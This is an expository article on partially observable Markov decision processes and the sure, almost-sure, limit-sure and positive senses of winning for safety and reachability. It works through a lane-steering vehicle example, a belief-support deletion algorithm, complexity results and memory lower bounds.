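# Almost-sure and positive winning under partial observability: can an AI agent with limited sensors be guaranteed safe?

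## Hidden states, beliefs and four senses of winning

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that can see only part of the world it acts on. The agent may be a robot with one camera, a car whose radar cannot reach behind a parked lorry, or a program that runs a machine from a few gauges. At each step the agent picks an action, the world changes partly by chance, and the agent receives an observation that may fit several situations. Researchers use the model to work out whether they can guarantee that such an agent will certainly stay out of danger, that it will do so with probability one, or only that it has some chance of doing so. Certainty and probability one are different guarantees, though for some tasks they are equivalent.

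*Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) set out the general framework, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence. Both papers were concerned with finding the strategy with the best average result. The stricter questions of whether a strategy can win with probability exactly one, or with probability above zero, belong to formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves that systems behave as specified. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) showed which of these questions an algorithm can answer.

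### The model

Kaelbling and colleagues start from a robot in a large office building. It has a map, but its motors sometimes carry it too far or not at all, and to its sensors a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. After a while the robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance that it is on the fifth. A POMDP describes such a situation with five ingredients:

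- A finite set $S$ of states. A state is a complete description of whatever matters for what happens next, such as the robot's floor, position and heading. The agent does not see it.
- A finite set $A$ of actions.
- Transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$: the chance that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- A finite set $Z$ of observations, with probabilities $O(z \mid s)$: the chance that the agent observes $z$ when the world is in state $s$.
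- A starting distribution, which gives the chance of each state at the outset.

Most textbook versions add a reward for each action in each state. Safety questions don't need these rewards. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) states that "rewards are irrelevant for computing safe sets". If every observation identifies the state that produced it, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP).

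The agent's history is the sequence $z_0 a_0 z_1 a_1 \dots z_n$ of everything it has observed and done. A strategy, or policy, is a rule that picks the next action from the history, possibly at random with probabilities that depend on the history. Partial observation handicaps the agent because a strategy must treat two situations with the same history the same way, even if one is harmless and the other is not. Memory helps because a robot that used only its latest observation would do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike.

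The word "Markov" stands for three assumptions. The next state depends only on the present state and action, so the route the robot took to an intersection makes no difference. The observation depends only on the present state, so a sensor that misreads a corner now is no more or less likely to misread it a second later. Both laws also stay fixed over time, so the motors do not wear out and the layout of the corridors does not change.

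These assumptions are less restrictive than they sound, since the modeller decides what goes into the state. If a camera stays dirty once it gets dirty, the modeller can add "dirty" to the state, and the assumptions hold again. This makes the model larger, and the modeller has to anticipate the dirt. The assumptions also exclude an opponent who studies the agent and adapts. For that case, Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*, use a different model with a second player, where the agent must win against everything that player might do.

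### Belief and belief support

A history grows without end, but there is a compact summary of it. The belief $b$ assigns to each state $s$ the probability $b(s)$ that the agent should give it in view of the whole history. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ and then observes $z$. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(z \mid s') \sum_{s \in S} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(z \mid b, a)}$$

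The sum gives the probability that the world is now in state $s'$, before the agent takes the new observation into account. Multiplying by $O(z \mid s')$ gives more weight to the states that are more likely to produce the observation $z$. Dividing by the denominator, which is the total probability of seeing $z$, makes the new probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that once the agent has the belief, no further information about past actions and observations would add to what it knows about the present state.

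Take a vehicle that stands still on either the left or the right side of a lane, with probability one half each. Its sensor reports the side correctly 99.9% of the time. The sensor reports "left". The numerator for the left side is $0.999 \times 0.5 = 0.4995$ and for the right side $0.001 \times 0.5 = 0.0005$. They add up to 0.5, so

$$b'(\text{left}) = \frac{0.4995}{0.5} = 0.999.$$

A second report of "left" raises this to about 0.999999, while a report of "right" would return it to one half. No finite number of readings raises it to exactly one.

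For many safety questions the exact figures do not matter, only which states remain possible. The belief support is the set of states to which the belief gives a probability above zero. It has its own update, which turns a support $B$ into

$$B' = \{\, s' \in S : O(z \mid s') > 0 \text{ and } P(s' \mid s, a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}.$$

This requires knowing only which transitions and observations are possible, not their probabilities. In the lane example, the support contains both sides before and after the reading. It would still contain both if the sensor were right only 51% of the time, and only a sensor that never errs would reduce it to one side.

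Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which belief and support behave differently. Four squares lie in a row, numbered from west to east, and square 3 is the goal. The agent can recognise the goal but can't tell the other squares apart. When it tries to move east, it does so with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west. If a move would take it off the end of the row, it stays where it is. At first, squares 1, 2 and 4 each have probability one third. After the agent moves east and does not see the goal, their probabilities are 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After a second such move, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The belief has shifted a long way toward square 4, but the support is still {1, 2, 4} and will stay so for as long as the agent keeps moving east and missing the goal.

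There are infinitely many beliefs but at most $2^{|S|} - 1$ supports, which is why algorithms usually work with supports. A model with 20 states can still have more than a million of them.

### Objectives

A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions, $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 s_2 \dots$, and an objective is the set of runs that count as success. Success depends on the true states, which the agent may not see, so an agent can fail and never find out. Let *Bad* be the set of states to avoid and *Goal* the set of states to reach, with no state in both.

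- Safety: no $s_k$ is in *Bad*.
- Reachability: some $s_k$ is in *Goal*.
- Reach-avoid: some $s_k$ is in *Goal* and no $s_k$ is in *Bad*.
- CoBüchi: $s_k$ is in *Bad* for only finitely many $k$. In other words, the run is safe from some time on.

The notation for safety objectives varies between papers. Chatterjee and colleagues put the safe states in the brackets, whereas *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) puts the unsafe states there.

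In many models an agent can satisfy the safety objective by doing nothing, so the reach-avoid objective also requires it to reach a goal. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) makes goal states and bad states absorbing, which means the world never leaves them. An agent that reaches the goal therefore cannot enter a bad state afterwards, and the first of these states it reaches decides the run.

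The coBüchi objective is much more lenient than safety. Every safe run satisfies it, but so does a run with a million collisions followed by none, and the last collision can come arbitrarily late. The objective suits failures from which a system can recover, such as a thermostat overshooting while it settles, but is of little use where the first failure is fatal.

### Sure, almost-sure, limit-sure and positive winning

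Once the starting belief $b$ and a strategy $\sigma$ are fixed, the model determines which runs are possible and how probable each set of runs is. $\mathrm{Out}_b(\sigma)$ denotes the set of possible runs, and $\Pr_b^\sigma(\varphi)$ denotes the probability that the run meets the objective $\varphi$. An agent can win in four standard senses. *A Survey of Partial-Observation Stochastic Parity Games*, by Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, presents the first three together.

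| Sense of winning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Sure | There is a strategy $\sigma$ with $\mathrm{Out}_b(\sigma) \subseteq \varphi$ |
| Almost-sure | There is a strategy $\sigma$ with $\Pr_b^\sigma(\varphi) = 1$ |
| Limit-sure | For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a strategy $\sigma_\varepsilon$ with $\Pr_b^{\sigma_\varepsilon}(\varphi) \geq 1 - \varepsilon$ |
| Positive | There is a strategy $\sigma$ with $\Pr_b^\sigma(\varphi) > 0$ |

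Each condition implies the ones below it. None of the implications works in reverse for every objective.

Tossing a coin forever shows the difference between sure and almost-sure winning. Suppose the goal is to see tails at least once. Winning is not sure, because every toss could land heads. But the probability of $n$ heads in a row is $(1/2)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so tails eventually appears with probability one. The same is true of a biased coin, as long as tails has a positive probability on each toss. Almost-sure winning doesn't guarantee success by any deadline, however. After 20 tosses of a fair coin, about one run in a million still has no tails. A machine that has to finish by a fixed time therefore needs a different kind of guarantee.

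For the safety objective, sure and almost-sure winning are equivalent. A run that breaks safety does so at a particular step, after only finitely many chance events, counting the agent's own random choices. Each event had a positive probability, so their product is positive too. A strategy that allows even one unsafe run therefore has a positive probability of harm, which is why Chatterjee and colleagues can treat the two senses as the same. Limit-sure winning is also equivalent to them for safety. If no strategy is surely safe, then under every strategy some unlucky sequence of chance events leads to a bad state within a number of steps that depends only on the size of the model. The probability of harm therefore has a positive lower bound that is the same for every strategy.

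Reachability is different, because an agent can be limit-sure winning without being almost-sure winning. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) describes a world that begins in a state $s_0$ and gives the agent no useful observations. The agent can wait or commit. Each time it waits, the world may move from $s_0$ to a second state $s_1$, say with probability one half. If the agent commits in $s_1$, it reaches the goal, and if it commits in $s_0$, it is trapped forever. An agent that waits $n$ times and then commits succeeds with probability $1 - (1/2)^n$, which is about 0.999 after ten waits. Waiting long enough brings the probability of failure below any positive bound, so the agent is limit-sure winning, but no single strategy succeeds with probability one. An agent that waits forever has probability zero of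 reaching the goal, because it never commits.

This happens because the agent cannot tell $s_0$ from $s_1$. If it could, it would wait for $s_1$ and then commit, and it would reach the goal almost surely. Asadi and colleagues note that almost-sure and limit-sure winning always coincide for reachability when the agent sees the full state.

If we add a clock that forces the agent to commit after one wait, its best chance of winning is one half, so it is positively winning but not winning in any stronger sense. Positive winning is a weak guarantee, since a one-in-a-billion chance of success satisfies it. Its absence is more informative, because if an agent is not positively winning, every strategy it could follow breaks the objective with probability one.

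The four senses also differ in how hard they are to check. Junges and colleagues use the fact that whether a belief is winning for almost-sure reach-avoid depends only on its support. An algorithm can therefore search the finitely many supports to find the winning region, the set of supports from which a winning strategy exists, although in the worst case the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of states. No algorithm can decide every case of limit-sure reachability, or of almost-sure winning with a coBüchi objective. A two-state example from Belly and colleagues shows why supports are not enough for the coBüchi objective. The agent receives no information while the world passes from $q_0$ to $q_1$ with probability one. The support soon becomes $\{q_0, q_1\}$ and never changes again. It shows that both states are possible but not how likely each one is, and the answer can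 depend on that.

### The limits of a winning claim

A POMDP is almost-sure winning if a suitable strategy exists in the model, which doesn't guarantee that a real machine will follow it. Junges and colleagues note that almost-sure reach-avoid strategies can need an amount of memory exponential in the number of states. An agent that learned by trial and error may also have learned a different strategy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports that even fully trained agents sometimes behaved unsafely in simulated environments when no program blocked unsafe actions.

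A winning claim also does not show that the model fits the world. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the planner already has "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics", which modellers seldom have. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, show how much a small error can matter, using a children's board game in which players roll a die and try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. With a fair die, the best strategy wins with probability 0.63. When the probability of each face can lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of being exactly 1/6, the best achievable chance of winning ranges from 0.43, under the probabilities least favourable to the players, to 0.80, under the most favourable.

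Almost-sure claims about safety and reach-avoid objectives are less sensitive to errors of this kind because, unlike claims about coBüchi objectives, they depend only on which events are possible. A wrong probability does no harm unless it is zero for a possible event or positive for an impossible one. According to Carr and colleagues, a model used for safety alone must include every transition that can really happen, and extra transitions only make the agent more cautious than necessary. For a reach-avoid objective, they require the model's possible transitions to match the real ones exactly, since the strategy might otherwise rely on a path to the goal that does not exist.

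Observations need the same care. Suppose a modeller rounds the accuracy of the 99.9% sensor in the lane example up to 100%. This removes wrong readings from the model. After a single reading, the support then contains only one side of the lane, so a strategy that steers by that reading counts as surely safe, even though the real sensor is wrong once in a thousand times.

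## A vehicle that must keep steering: when safety can be made certain

A vehicle drives along a road with a line down the middle. At each step it is either left of the line (L) or right of it (R), and it must steer left or right. If it steers towards the line, it ends up in L or R with probability 1/2 each. If it steers away from the line, it leaves the road. The model has three states, L, R and Off, and the safety objective is never to enter Off.

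| State | Steer left | Steer right |
|---|---|---|
| L | Off | L or R, probability 1/2 each |
| R | L or R, probability 1/2 each | Off |

Only steering right is safe in L, and only steering left is safe in R, so the vehicle has to know its side every time it steers. It loses that knowledge with each turn towards the line, which leaves it equally likely to be on either side. Whether it can be certain of staying on the road depends on what it can learn from its sensor between turns.

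### Three sensors

An exact sensor always reports the true side. The vehicle steers right when the sensor reads "left" and left when it reads "right", and no possible run takes it off the road. The vehicle needs to remember only the latest reading.

Now suppose that each reading is wrong with probability 0.1%, independently of the others. The vehicle starts in L and knows it, so its first turn, to the right, is safe. It is then in L or R, and the sensor reads "left". The belief in L is now 0.999, but the support is {L, R}. Steering right is fatal if the vehicle is in R, a risk of 0.1%, and steering left is fatal if it is in L, a risk of 99.9%, so neither action is certainly safe. Earlier readings do not help, because each turn towards the line makes the two sides equally likely again. The vehicle's best strategy is to follow the sensor, which carries a 0.1% risk at every turn after the first,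 so over an endless drive it leaves the road with probability one.

A third sensor reads "unclear" 20% of the time and otherwise reports the true side. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) models sensors of this kind, which report either the exact value they monitor or nothing. This sensor alone does not make the vehicle safe. After an "unclear" reading, the support is {L, R} and the vehicle still has to steer, so it guesses, and half of these guesses take it off the road. The risk is therefore 10% per turn, a hundred times the risk with the 0.1% sensor.

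The comparison changes if the vehicle can also stop and take another reading. With the "unclear" sensor, it can stay stopped until the sensor reports a side and then steer towards the line, which is certainly safe. With the 0.1% sensor, no number of readings rules out either side, so the vehicle is certainly safe only if it never steers again once it has lost track of its side.

Chatterjee, Chmelik and Majumdar (2012), in *Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games*, distinguish "partial but correct information", which the "unclear" sensor gives, from "complete but uncertain information", which the 0.1% sensor gives. They show that one framework covers both. To turn a model with unreliable readings into a standard one, the modeller adds the reading to the state. The vehicle's state becomes a pair such as (R, "left"), meaning it is on the right while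 the sensor shows "left", and the agent sees only the second entry. The enlarged model has at most the square of the original number of states, so the translation takes little computation, and any algorithm for standard POMDPs applies to it.

Safety can sometimes be guaranteed even when a sensor gives wrong readings. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves towards a wall with two doors, one between heights 0 and 1 and the other between heights 2 and 3. The robot starts at an unknown height between 0 and 6 and can change its height by at most 1 per step. It gets a single height reading, six steps before the wall. The reading is always either exactly 1 too high or exactly 1 too low, and the robot never finds out which.

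The robot can still be certain of getting through. Let $w$ be the reading plus all the height changes the robot has made since. Its true height is either $w - 1$ or $w + 1$. The robot steers until $w$ is 1.5. Its true height is then 0.5 or 2.5, and each is inside a door. Six steps are enough, because the reading lies between −1 and 7 and is therefore at most 5.5 away from 1.5.

The robot succeeds because one plan is safe in both situations it cannot tell apart. The vehicle has no such plan, because the action that is safe in L is fatal in R. The robot also has to keep track of exactly which heights are possible. If it remembered only that its height was between $w - 1$ and $w + 1$, it could not rule out heights between 1 and 2, where it would hit the wall.

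### An algorithm that deletes unsafe supports

For larger models an algorithm can do this reasoning. It works on belief supports:

1. List all belief supports that contain no bad state.
2. For each support $B$ on the list, look for an action that keeps the agent on the list. Whatever observation follows the action, the updated support must be on the list too. If no action has this property, delete $B$.
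3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

The supports that remain on the list form the winning region. Each has an action that cannot lead off the list, so if an agent tracks its support and always takes such an action, its support stays on the list forever. The true state is always in the support, and no support on the list contains a bad state, so the agent never reaches one. A shield uses the same list to block a learning agent's actions when they could lead off it.

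The vehicle has three states, so it has seven supports. Removing the four that contain Off leaves {L}, {R} and {L, R} on the list. With the 0.1% sensor and no way to stop, the algorithm runs as follows.

In the first pass, the algorithm deletes {L, R} because steering either way may be fatal. It keeps {L} because steering right from there leads to {L, R} whatever the sensor reading, and {L, R} was still on the list when the pass began. It keeps {R} for the same reason, with the directions reversed. In the second pass, steering right from {L} leads to {L, R}, which is no longer on the list, and steering left leads off the road, so the algorithm deletes {L}. It deletes {R} likewise. The list is now empty, so even a vehicle that knows its side at the start cannot be certain of staying on the road.

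| Sensor | Can the vehicle stop? | Deleted in pass 1 | Deleted in pass 2 | Winning region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | No | {L, R} | None | {L}, {R} |
| Wrong 0.1% of the time | No | {L, R} | {L}, {R} | Empty |
| Sometimes "unclear", never wrong | No | {L, R} | {L}, {R} | Empty |
| Sometimes "unclear", never wrong | Yes | None | – | {L}, {R}, {L, R} |
| Wrong 0.1% of the time | Yes | None | – | {L}, {R}, {L, R} |

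The bottom two rows have the same winning region, although only the vehicle with the "unclear" sensor can keep driving. In both cases {L, R} stays on the list because stopping is safe there. With the "unclear" sensor, stopping eventually leads to {L} or {R}, where the vehicle can steer safely. With the 0.1% sensor, stopping always leads back to {L, R}, so the vehicle stays parked for good, which still satisfies the safety objective.

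If a support is winning, so is every smaller support inside it, because an action that is safe in every state of the larger support is also safe in every state of the smaller one. Junges and colleagues use this property to save a great deal of storage, since a program needs to keep only the largest winning supports. For a vehicle that can stop, the only one is {L, R}.

### Why certainty and probability one coincide for safety

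The algorithm looks for strategies that keep every possible run safe, which is called sure winning. For safety objectives, this is equivalent to almost-sure winning, because any violation occurs after finitely many chance events and therefore has positive probability.

Take a strategy $\sigma$ under which some possible run reaches a bad state, and let $k$ be the step at which it does so. Write $h_i$ for the agent's history up to step $i$ of this run, and $b$ for the belief at the start. The probability that the world follows the run exactly for its first $k$ steps is

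$$b(s_0)\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\sigma(a_i \mid h_i)\,P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i)\,O(z_{i+1}\mid s_{i+1}).$$

The run is possible, so each of these finitely many factors is positive, and so is their product. Every run that begins this way breaks the safety objective, so $\sigma$ is not almost-sure winning. Conversely, if no possible run under a strategy breaks the objective, the strategy succeeds with probability one.

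The proof depends on the violation happening at a definite time. In their survey of partial-observation games, Chatterjee and colleagues likewise note that counterexamples to safety are always finite. A run that never reaches its goal, such as an endless series of heads when the goal is tails, does not fail at any particular moment.

The proof so far shows that if no strategy is surely safe, every strategy has a positive risk. Limit-sure winning could still be possible, because a sequence of strategies might bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero. Each strategy might delay the fatal run longer than the one before, or choose the fatal action less often. To rule this out, we need a single positive lower bound on the risk that holds for every strategy.

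### The smallest risk that remains

The order in which the algorithm deletes supports provides such a bound. A support has rank $r$ if the algorithm deletes it in pass $r$, and rank 0 if it contains a bad state. A support of rank $r$ has no safe action, so after any action at least one possible observation leads to a support of lower rank.

Suppose the starting support has rank $r$ and the strategy does not randomise. After each of its actions, we can pick an observation that lowers the rank. Within $r$ steps the rank reaches 0, so a bad state is possible given these observations. Some path of states therefore begins in the starting support, produces exactly these observations and ends in that bad state.

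Let $b$ now stand for the smallest positive probability in the starting belief. Let $\eta$ be the smallest positive probability with which any action produces a particular next state together with a particular observation. If the state determines the observation, as in many papers, $\eta$ is simply the smallest positive transition probability. The path has probability at least $b\,\eta^{r}$. A model with $n$ states has fewer than $2^n$ supports and each pass deletes at least one, so $r$ is below $2^n$, and

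$$\Pr(\text{a bad state within } 2^n \text{ steps}) \;\geq\; b\,\eta^{2^n}.$$

Randomising does not help. Over a fixed number of steps there are finitely many deterministic plans, and a randomised strategy is equivalent to picking one of them at random at the start. Each plan carries at least this much risk, so any mixture of them does too.

In a safety problem, therefore, either some strategy has no risk or every strategy has at least some fixed positive risk. For safety, limit-sure winning is the same as sure and almost-sure winning.

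Asadi and colleagues prove without counting supports that such a minimum risk exists. Suppose that for every number of steps, some plan avoids all risk for that long. The risk-free plans then form a tree in which each plan branches into the longer plans that extend it. The tree never ends, and it has finitely many branches at each point because there are finitely many plans of each length. By König's lemma, such a tree contains an endless path, which here is a strategy without any risk. So if no risk-free strategy exists, there is some number of steps within which every plan carries a risk, and because there are finitely many plans of that length, there is a smallest risk. This argument is shorter but does not produce a figure.

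The lower bound on risk from counting supports is usually far too low. For a vehicle that has the 0.1% sensor and starts on a known side, $n = 3$, $b = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5 \times 0.001 = 0.0005$. The formula gives a risk of at least $4 \times 10^{-27}$ within eight steps, but the true minimum is about 0.7%. The actual rank of {L} is 2, which gives a better bound of $0.0005^2 = 2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ within two steps, still far below the true minimum of 0.1%.

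In larger models the true minimum risk may itself be extremely small. With 20 states and $\eta = 0.1$, the formula rules out only risks below one in $10^{1{,}048{,}576}$. A proof that safety cannot be guaranteed is therefore no evidence that a system is dangerous. Finding out how dangerous it is requires calculating with the actual probabilities.

For objectives other than safety, almost-sure and limit-sure winning can differ, as in the example where an agent must wait for a hidden change before it commits. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) shows that the two coincide for all parity objectives, a broad class that includes reachability and coBüchi, in models where every transition has some chance of revealing the new state exactly. The "unclear" sensor satisfies this condition, but the 0.1% sensor does not. In the waiting example, an agent that occasionally gets an exact reading can wait until it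 sees that the change has happened.

### How hard the question is to answer

The algorithm may need nearly as many passes as there are supports, and in each pass it goes through every remaining support. Its running time therefore grows exponentially with the number of states. EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved in exponential time.

Deciding whether a POMDP is almost-sure winning for safety is EXPTIME-complete. This means the problem can be solved in exponential time, and every other problem solvable in exponential time can be translated into it in polynomial time. Some of those problems provably need exponential time, so no algorithm can answer the safety question in polynomial time for every model. This result does not depend on an unproved conjecture, as the hardness of NP-complete problems does.

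The proof of hardness translates computations of an alternating Turing machine with limited memory into safety problems. An alternating Turing machine is an idealised computer in which two opponents take turns choosing the next step. A common method makes the agent write out the computation symbol by symbol, while the world secretly picks one memory cell to check and moves to a bad state if the agent gets that cell wrong. Because the agent does not know which cell the world picked, it can be certain of staying safe only if it gets every cell right, which requires it to carry out a winning computation.

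The safety question is hard because some information is hidden from the agent. According to the survey by Chatterjee and colleagues, it can be answered in linear time if the agent sees the full state. If the agent sees nothing, the question is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Such problems are no harder than EXPTIME-complete ones and may be easier. An agent without sensors can only follow a fixed sequence of actions, whereas an agent with partial sensors needs a plan for every sequence of readings.

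### How much the agent must remember

The vehicle needs only its latest reading, and the robot between the doors needs to remember only a single number. In *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, Chatterjee and colleagues construct models in which a safe agent needs far more memory.

The ten-loop version of their construction has loops of length 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29, the first ten prime numbers, which gives 129 loop states in all. There is also a start state, which the agent recognises, and a bad state. From the start, the world enters the first position of a randomly chosen loop. All the loop states look alike, so the agent never learns which loop it is in. It has ten numbered actions and an eleventh, #.

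- A numbered action normally moves the world one position forward in its loop with probability 1/2, and back to the start with probability 1/2. At the last position of a loop, the next position is the first one again.
- Action 1 is fatal at the last position of the first loop, action 2 at the last position of the second loop, and so on.
- Action # is fatal everywhere except at the last position of a loop. There it leads back to the start.

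The agent can stay safe by counting its steps since it entered a loop. At step 12, for instance, the loops of length 2 and 3 would be at their last position, since 12 is divisible by both, but the loop of length 5 would not. Action 3 is fatal only at the end of the loop of length 5, so it is safe at this step whichever loop the agent is in. At every step not divisible by all ten primes, some numbered action is safe for the same reason.

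The first step divisible by all of them is their product, 6,469,693,230. At that step, every loop would be at its last position. Each numbered action is fatal in one of the loops, and only # is safe. At every earlier step, # would be fatal in at least one loop, so the agent must choose # at step 6,469,693,230 and not before.

An agent with fewer memory states than this cannot do so. Inside a loop it receives the same observation at every step, so with too few memory states it must eventually return to an earlier one and then cycle. Its memory state at the critical step is therefore one it was also in at an earlier step. If it plays # in that memory state, it has played # too early. If it plays a numbered action, that action is fatal in one of the ten loops. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that randomising does not remove the need for memory. An agent with too little memory has a fixed positive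 risk each time it leaves the start, and since it keeps returning there, it reaches the bad state with probability one and so is not even positively winning.

Although the loops grow slowly, the product of their lengths grows exponentially, so an agent can need a number of memory states exponential in the size of the model. Exponential memory is always enough, because a safe agent only has to remember its current support, the set of states it could be in.

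Running the strategy takes much less memory than these numbers suggest. A counter that goes up to 6,469,693,230 takes 33 bits, and an agent can track its support with one bit per state of the model. The exponential growth mainly affects the program that has to find the strategy.

The long count is also needed only by an agent that has to be certain. At each step in a loop, the world returns to the start with probability 1/2, so fewer than one in $10^{30}$ visits to a loop lasts more than 100 steps. An agent that could count only to 100 would eventually fail with probability 1, but almost certainly not within the lifetime of any machine.

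A variant of the loops shows how long a failure can take to become possible. If # is fatal everywhere and there are no returns to the start, the agent can still avoid all risk for more than six billion steps by choosing its actions as before. After that, every action is fatal in at least one loop, so the agent has to accept a risk of at least 10%. A model with 131 states can thus be unsafe under every strategy, even though a billion-step test of this agent would find nothing wrong. The variant also reveals an error in one of the paper's lemmas, which states that an unavoidable risk shows up within $n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of states. The paper's hardness proof uses the correct number, $2^n$, and the lemma's conclusion still holds with it.

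Some useful problems can be solved despite the exponential worst case. Pan and colleagues wrote a program, Verena, that first examines short safe runs to work out what the agent should remember, such as the number $w$ for the robot between the doors, and then searches for safe actions based on that memory alone. They tested it on 30 problems from drone flight, landing control, robot navigation and network traffic control, all with infinitely many states and actions, so listing all supports is impossible. Verena settled 29 of them, either by finding a safe strategy or by proving that there is none, with a median time of 15.6 seconds. These problems suit the method because a few well-chosen quantities capture everything the agent needs to know, which may not be true of other systems.

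### Only the possible transitions matter

The deletion algorithm doesn't use probabilities, because updating a support doesn't require them. If the vehicle crossed the line with probability 0.9 or 0.001 instead of 1/2, the table of winning regions would stay the same. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* relies on this to compute shields from a partial model that records the possible transitions without their probabilities.

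Certain safety does not require the probabilities to stay fixed. For safety, Chatterjee and colleagues replace chance with an opponent who may choose any possible transition, and the winning states are the same. A strategy that is safe against such an opponent is also safe if the probabilities drift over time, depend on the past or are unknown. With an exact sensor, the vehicle stays on the road even if a hostile passenger decides at every turn whether it crosses the line. Certain safety is therefore more robust than any guarantee stated as a percentage, because it still holds when one of the Markov assumptions fails, although it does not cover events that the modeller left out.

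Ignoring the probabilities also has a drawback. The algorithm gives the same result for a sensor that is wrong once in a trillion readings as for one that is wrong half the time, and the opposite result for an exact sensor. At ten readings a second, the first sensor would be wrong about once every 3,000 years.

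## A sensor that may be faulty from the start: when safety is only possible

Two sensors can be wrong equally often and still give a vehicle very different prospects. Suppose the steering vehicle from before cannot stop and is equally likely to start on either side of the line, without knowing which. The first sensor gives a wrong reading 0.1% of the time, independently of its other readings. The second has a 0.1% chance of a wiring fault that permanently inverts it, so that it reads "right" whenever the vehicle is on the left and "left" whenever it is on the right. Without the fault, it is never wrong. With either sensor, any single reading has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and the vehicle cannot be certain of staying on the road.

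With independent errors, the vehicle survives each turn with probability at most 0.999. Its probability of surviving 1,000 turns is at most $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, and its probability of surviving 10,000 turns is at most about 0.005%. These bounds tend to zero, so the probability of surviving forever is zero and the vehicle is not even positively winning.

Now suppose the second sensor reads "left". The sensor is sound with probability 0.999, in which case the vehicle is on the left and can safely steer right. Otherwise, with probability 0.001, the sensor is inverted, the vehicle is on the right, and steering right takes it off the road. If the vehicle is still on the road after this turn, its sensor must be sound, and the vehicle can safely follow it from then on. This strategy keeps the vehicle on the road forever with probability 0.999. It is positively winning but not almost-surely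 winning, because no strategy avoids the risk on the first turn.

In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles with the first sensor, about 368 would still be on the road after 1,000 turns, and probably none after 10,000. In a fleet with the second sensor, on average one vehicle would leave the road at the first turn, and the rest would never leave it.

With the second sensor, what the vehicle learns remains useful. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, study models in which the present state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. Once an agent in such a model knows its state, it never loses track of it. The model with the wiring fault has this property if a state records both the vehicle's side and the condition of its sensor. If a vehicle on the left with a working sensor steers right and reads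 "right", it must now be on the right with a working sensor. With independent errors, the same reading could come from either side.

The vehicle does not need to know how common the fault is. The sensor reading can be modeled as something the vehicle observes, and the two possible wirings as two environments. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) calls a transition "revealing" if the agent can tell from it for certain which environment it is in, and surviving the first turn is such a transition. A vehicle that tosses a coin to decide whether to trust its first reading survives forever with probability 1/2 in either environment. If it also knew which side it started on, it could tell from its first reading whether the sensor was faulty before it had to turn, and it could be certain of staying on the road.

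### Positive safety needs a state that is certainly safe

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that positive safety always depends on a state like the one the vehicle reaches after its first turn. Their lemma concerns any POMDP in which some strategy $\sigma$ keeps the agent safe forever with positive probability. It states that there is then a state $q$ with two properties:

- The agent can reach $q$ with positive probability without first visiting a bad state.
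- An agent that knows it is in $q$ has a strategy that is certainly safe.

To prove this, suppose that $\sigma$ never reaches such a state. Let $n$ be the number of states, let $\eta$ be the smallest positive probability in the model, and let $N = 2^n$. The bound from counting supports applies to every state that the agent can reach while still safe: whatever strategy it follows from there, it has a risk of at least $\eta^N$ within the next $N$ steps. It makes no difference what $\sigma$ remembers. The rest of $\sigma$ is simply one more strategy that starts from the present state, and by the Markov assumptions the past has no further influence on the world. The agent therefore survives each block of $N$ steps with probability at most $1 - \eta^N$, given that it survived the blocks before, and so

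$$\Pr(\text{safe for } kN \text{ steps}) \;\leq\; (1-\eta^{N})^k.$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as $k$ grows. So $\sigma$ has no chance of staying safe forever, which contradicts the assumption.

This proof uses $2^n$ steps in place of the paper's mistaken $n$, and Belly and colleagues prove that $2^n - 1$ are enough.

The lemma also implies that the vehicle that cannot stop and has the sensor that sometimes reads "unclear" leaves the road with probability one. Its winning region is empty, so it has no certainly safe state to reach.

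An algorithm for positive safety follows from the lemma, in two stages:

1. Run the deletion algorithm on belief supports, and collect every state that appears in a support that remains.
2. Draw a graph with an arrow from one state to another wherever some action can take the world from the first to the second. Find every state from which a path through safe states leads to a collected state.

The agent is positively winning exactly if its starting support contains at least one state found in the second stage. Its strategy is to pick a path to a collected state, take the actions along that path, and then behave as if it had arrived. With positive probability the world follows the path, and from then on the agent is safe forever. Otherwise, the agent may be acting on a false assumption, which positive winning allows.

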